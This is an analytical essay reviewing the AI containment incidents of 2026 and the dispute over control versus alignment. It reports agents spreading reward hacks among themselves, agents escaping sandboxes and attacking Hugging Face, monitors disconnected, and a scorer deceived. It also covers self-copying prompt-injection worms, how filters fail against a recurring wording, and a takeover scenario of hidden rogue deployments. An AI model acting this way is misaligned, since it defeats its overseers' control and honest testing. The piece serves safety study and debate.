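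The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. These results are encouraging, but a model can accurately state its next action without explaining why it chose it, and a monitor also needs that reason to decide whether a change to a program is an honest repair.

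### Cheating that spreads between agents

Siren tests agents one at a time, but in July OpenAI's agents shared a message board, and the group did things that most of its members might never have tried alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how one agent's cheating affects others. The experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six leading models, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

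Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass a test or write code that treated a test's inputs as a special case. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

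| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments on GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences are convincing because in some experiments Vaid changed only the label on an identical cheat, and agents were much more likely to copy it when it was labeled as accepted. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. They also learn a working method from the cheat, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection.

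Agents often started cheating without a planted example. In one experiment, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. As in Siren, the wording of the job strongly affected whether agents followed the rules.

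Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These agents broke a rule about a test inside the sandbox, and none of them tried to escape. But if escape attempts spread in the same way, an operator can't work out the risk of a box with many agents by testing one. If 16 agents work independently and each has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats. If the system has accepted that cheat and the other agents can see it, most of them may cheat too. An agent's chance of trying to leave would likewise depend on what the agents around it have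 done, and the average could be low even if hundreds try at once in an occasional run.

The experiments didn't test monitors that watch agents at work and stop them. The closest test was of the AI reviewer in the last row of the table, which read finished code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The reviewer didn't contain the cheating because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. In a box with many agents, a monitor that blocks an action may also need to keep the other agents from learning about it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

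Warnings also worked better before the record accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. When two honest agents posted warnings about an unlabelled cheat, only 2 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 61 of 80 without a warning. In July, hardly any of OpenAI's agents had considered alerting people, so operators would probably have to arrange for such warnings.

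The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A few agents like this might slow the spread of cheating in a mixed group, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Replacing the agent between problems also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and was 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. Operators can therefore limit the spread of cheating by replacing agents between tasks and restricting what the old ones pass on. This works less well if the model has already learned the behaviour in training, as may have happened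 at OpenAI.

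## How researchers judge confinement at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, people who had followed the year's escapes agreed on most of what had happened but not on what to learn from it. Some blamed the boxes and wanted better control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do, whatever its aims, and includes sandboxes and monitors. Others blamed the agents and wanted better alignment, which means giving the system the aims its developers intended, so that it doesn't try to get out.

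### Precautions the companies skipped

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), most cybersecurity practitioners and most of the technology industry outside AI think that the companies neglected basic precautions and that the incidents therefore reveal little about what a good box can do.

They have a strong case. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* mainly to assess other people's arguments, but he criticises OpenAI sharply in it. He points to the warning that its staff ignored in May and to the company's decision in July to rebuild the crashed service without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Neither lapse resulted from the limits of security engineering.

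Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace said in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* (2026) that developers must specify which methods are unacceptable as well as what counts as success. He said the surrounding infrastructure must enforce those limits, because nobody should rely on the model to respect them. Ilia Kolochenko, the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Anthropic's disclosure an unimpressive marketing move and said that new models were getting "dumber" because their training data was getting worse. Later tests don't support him, since the newest models reason better without writing anything down and get out of weak sandboxes unnoticed more often.

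Practitioners have long assumed that some software flaws are unknown, so they divide networks to limit how far an intruder can go after getting through one barrier, and they investigate alarms. Either practice might have stopped the July attack, even though OpenAI's agents also used flaws that the software's developer didn't know about and for which no repair existed.

The practitioners' argument is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on which precautions count as known. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a warning from the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. Many companies would have considered a virtual machine a sound precaution. Anthropic's report that standard isolation software held across its products doesn't contradict the warning, since most of the agents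 in those products were not trying to get out. Jones himself thinks existing tools need to change. He said many of them judge one action at a time, while an agent can do harm through a long series of actions that each look acceptable.

### Why many safety researchers blame alignment

Many AI safety researchers, including some at Redwood Research, think the main failure was in the agents. A better sandbox would have kept the agents in, but they would still have been inclined to cheat, and a more capable generation with the same inclination might escape it too. If agents also learn to reason covertly, people will have less warning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough if models keep improving. He writes that developers need to fix the training, and that "We do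 not know how to do that."

A critique of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, suggests how training could produce such agents. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a collection of online reactions, quotes David Spies, who examined the test. ExploitGym's designers knew that agents could solve some tasks in unintended ways. They left those solutions in and had a language model judge afterwards whether an agent had used the intended one. This does little harm in a test, but if training tasks have similar faults, models may learn that cheating works better than honest work.

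More cases followed the same pattern. According to the notes to *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident*, a Redwood podcast, OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, a day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, that it had paused internal use of another unreleased model. That model had escaped its sandbox and posted a proposed change to a public software project. In late September, Green recounts, OpenAI caught an agent in contact with an outside chatbot and paused further training runs of its latest internal model. Agents were still looking for ways out after OpenAI had had two months to tighten its boxes, but this time the company caught the agent and stopped the runs, as the practitioners would have advised in May.

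Buck Shlegeris of Redwood warned others concerned about misalignment not to overclaim, because he worried they would look foolish when more evidence came out. In a post that *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reproduces, he called it invalid to argue that the attack shows current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, though the company hadn't said whether it had. He also wasn't sure that such training would have prevented the attack, because publicly released models cheat too.

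His caution applies best to the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. A few agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had presumably been through OpenAI's usual training. Their behavior is evidence that this training isn't enough, but only weak evidence, because they joined a group that was already cheating, and agents readily copy cheating they have seen succeed.

### A stronger agent in six months

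Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She said developers can harden their sandboxes, but in six months their agents will be much more capable and, if their motives are the same, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards so that models are no longer inclined to cheat. She also wants rules that apply equally to every company.

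Her argument holds only if the motives persist and the agents improve faster than the sandboxes. If either condition fails, a hardened sandbox may keep working for years.

Cotra goes much further in her essay for Planned Obsolescence, where she speaks only for herself. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company without anyone noticing. These agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they could gain control of the company and the development of later models.

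When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader answered, "Just unplug the internet on whatever box they're on". This is mostly good advice for a hacking test, as long as nothing the agents can reach is connected to the internet. It helps much less in Cotra's scenario, where the agents never need to leave. They do damage using access the company gave them for its own work, so the company can't remove that access without giving up the work.

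The takeover scenario also needs many things to go wrong in order, but these steps aren't independent. If the agents manage early on to weaken the systems that watch them, each later step becomes easier. The forecast is therefore hard to dismiss by multiplying small chances together, though Cotra doesn't estimate how likely the early steps are to succeed. She admits that the July agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky".

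### The middle position of Kapoor and Narayanan

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who have long argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects people can manage, responded to both camps in September. They agree with the practitioners that the incidents are mainly a security problem, that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately, and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods to a new field. They argue that nobody has solved the control of more capable agents, and that people will keep control of them only by investing enough in it.

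Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the safety community partly about what an escape leads to. They say that community treats a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, because it assumes an endless list of harms the agent might do. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to identify particular harms and build defences against each, including biological risks and risks from military AI. They consider hacking urgent because agents can carry it out on their own. They think agents may soon give attackers an advantage over defenders, and although they aren't certain, they think the evidence already justifies urgent action.

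This approach has an advantage for anyone who runs a box, because defences outside the box work against human criminals as well as escaped agents. Its weakness is that people have to anticipate each harm. Earlier writers on superintelligence worried mostly about harms nobody would anticipate. For a moderately capable agent, a list drawn up by skilled people should cover much more of what could happen than it would for a superintelligence.

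Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra investment in control is likely to do more good than extra investment in alignment. Halving the chance that an agent tries to escape prevents as many escapes as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds, so extra money does more good on whichever costs less to halve. Their best evidence for control is that companies had left known control techniques unused, so some large reductions should be cheap. Control is also easier to check than an agent's disposition.

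An advocate of alignment could reply that control becomes less effective as agents get stronger. A sandbox that stops nine attempts in ten this year may stop five in ten next year, whereas a good disposition might carry over from one model to the next. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had already argued against the pair's earlier thesis that control is enough even without alignment. The pair's claim about extra investment is more modest, and someone could accept it while believing that both control and alignment are necessary.

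Anthropic's Siren results, which came out after the essay, complicate its argument. The sharp fall in misuse between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 came from a change in the models' behavior rather than in how Anthropic confined them, so alignment can apparently improve a great deal from one version to the next. But nobody can say what another such improvement would take, whereas operators already know how to add clear rules and an action checker.

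Kapoor and Narayanan call for research into better control, work that turns existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They also want governments to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Their emphasis on organisations fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI already had suitable monitors but wasn't using them where they were needed.

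### What they say they got wrong

They had expected safety problems to come mainly from the widespread use of models, and paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing them. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Finally, they underestimated how far ahead of its other skills a model could get in one field, and so how fast AI could improve at hacking.

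The pair can easily add tests to the list of dangerous activities. Their misplaced confidence in companies is more serious, because they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments do the right things. They now propose standards and liability instead of trusting companies to act unprompted, which is a reasonable correction but depends heavily on politics.

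They still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis, which here means that warnings come before disasters. The rogue agents of 2026 became famous while they were bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely even to the small harm they did. Cotra fears the opposite, because the same agents put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have aimed it at human investigators.

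The record so far favours Kapoor and Narayanan, but it would look much the same if she were right, because people mostly learn about agents that hide badly. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* makes a related point by comparing the attack to the light rain at the outer edge of an approaching hurricane, which doesn't show that hurricanes are mild. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by how little damage the attack did, but a weaker one to Kapoor and Narayanan, who value the attack as a warning and want people to act on it.

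### Instructions that pass between boxes

Green worries about instructions that spread from agent to agent, which a stronger sandbox wouldn't prevent. OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another that changed what the recipients did, even though each agent had its own sandbox. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm made of text would need a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the message on. He thinks that personal assistants connected to email, office chat and shared documents would supply both. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves, but by the end of September Green knew of no case outside a laboratory.

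Whether such a message spreads depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent writes to (k) and the fraction of those that the message takes over (q). On average, each hijacked agent creates k × q more. If each one writes to 20 others and the message takes over 4% of them, each produces 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak dies out after about five agents in all, since 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. At 6%, each produces 1.2 more, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to infect.

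A mediocre monitor has a better chance against an outbreak than against a single escape, because it only has to catch enough of the messages, not any particular one. If a filter blocks half of the messages at random, each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.6 others instead of 1.2, and the average outbreak stops at 2.5 agents. But real filters don't miss at random. A wording that gets past a filter once will probably get past every copy of it, and a wording that hijacks one assistant may hijack most others built on the same model. The filter may therefore stop nearly all attempted outbreaks and do almost nothing against the remaining few.

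A personal assistant needs email to do its job, so its operators have to limit what it may do with that channel. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach something, from bounded authority, which determines what it may do once there. In its example, rules limited which booking service a gym's agent could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI wants systems to check who is behind each action, what the action is, what it affects and the conditions under which it happens. When one agent delegates to another, the authority should shrink at each step. A hijacked assistant could then still persuade other agents, but it couldn't give them powers it lacked.

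### Two disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement concerns how fast defences improve. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that AI systems are improving very quickly and that nobody yet knows how to control them safely, or whether people will learn in time if companies keep racing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against rogue agents as they act. He sees this need as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

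If Pachocki is right, stronger models also produce stronger guards, and the battle Cotra describes isn't necessarily a losing one. But those guards have to be aligned, so this kind of control can't replace alignment. A guard with one narrow job and little access needs less alignment than an unconfined agent, because it has fewer ways to do damage. Fixed limits on files and networks require no alignment. Neither side has measured the rates its argument depends on. A fair comparison would test successive models against the same well-maintained sandbox, and successive sandboxes against the same model.

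The other factual dispute is whether monitors can keep up with the agents they watch. The most recent evidence, the UK AI Security Institute's December findings, favours the pessimists. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also quotes a Reuters report in which one unnamed person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models. That is thin evidence, and METR's list of earlier incidents includes no successful case of disconnecting a monitor.

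The optimists can point out that the institute's worst results came from its weakest sandbox. Companies can also slow the decline. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against the bad intentions they write down, even if its models then misbehave more openly. A company that follows this policy may look worse than a rival whose models have learned to keep such intentions out of what they write. Counts of visible misbehaviour are therefore a poor way to compare companies or to judge whether the problem is growing.

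### What "reliable" means

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a box is reliable. A security engineer usually calls a box reliable if failures are rare, people notice them and the damage can be repaired. Someone who thinks a single escape could be irreversible calls it reliable only if it never fails.

Suppose ten companies each run a box with a 1% chance of a serious failure per year. Together they should expect one failure over ten years, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If a failure costs $10 million to repair, each company loses an average of $100,000 a year, which may be small compared with the value of what its agents produce. If one failure could be permanent and worldwide, a 63% chance is intolerable. To keep the combined ten-year risk below 1%, each company would need to cut its yearly chance of failure to about 1 in 10,000.

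The stricter standard is also much harder to demonstrate. The ten companies together would need about 30 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1%, and about 3,000 years to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, so a good record can't meet the stricter standard. Staged attacks can provide evidence faster, but only about the kinds of attack that people think to stage.

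Yampolskiy's claim that confinement is at best temporary reflects this stricter standard, since he was writing about a superintelligence that needs to escape only once. Practitioners who say that known methods work can also be right, because they mostly mean that failures are rare and repairable. For a moderately capable agent, this looser standard seems the better starting point, because people found and stopped every known escape of 2026. It would no longer be adequate if an escaped agent could prevent people from repairing the damage, as in Cotra's rogue deployment. Her dated forecast therefore matters even to people who find her larger scenario far-fetched.

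### What would change their minds

The practitioners would have to reconsider if a company took the precautions they recommend, acted promptly on its alarms, and still suffered a serious escape. No known case from 2026 fits that description. OpenAI's September incident comes closest, but the company caught the agent.

Researchers who blame confinement failures on poor alignment should become more hopeful if stronger agents don't exploit gaps in their confinement during ordinary work, when they have no reason to suspect a test. A steady fall over several model generations in attempts to get around restrictions, like those Anthropic counted for Mythos Preview, would be stronger evidence than any single test score. It would persuade people who expect agents to hide their aims only if examinations of the models' internal activity also found no sign of concealment.

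Cotra's forecast will be due for checking in early 2027. It wouldn't be refuted if no rogue deployment were known by then, because she predicts only that agents could run one, and a real one would be secret. A staged exercise inside an AI company could count against the forecast if agents told to keep a hidden group running repeatedly failed while people seriously tried to find them.

Green would worry more if a self-copying message spread among ordinary personal assistants, and less if assistants learned to treat other agents' messages as information and seldom as orders. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on people having time to react, so a first serious harm from an agent that had given no smaller warning would weaken their view most. Their view would also be weaker if a company invested heavily in control and still became less able to control its agents. Another year in which companies had the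 tools but left them switched off would weaken it too, though that would be evidence about the companies rather than about whether the tools work.
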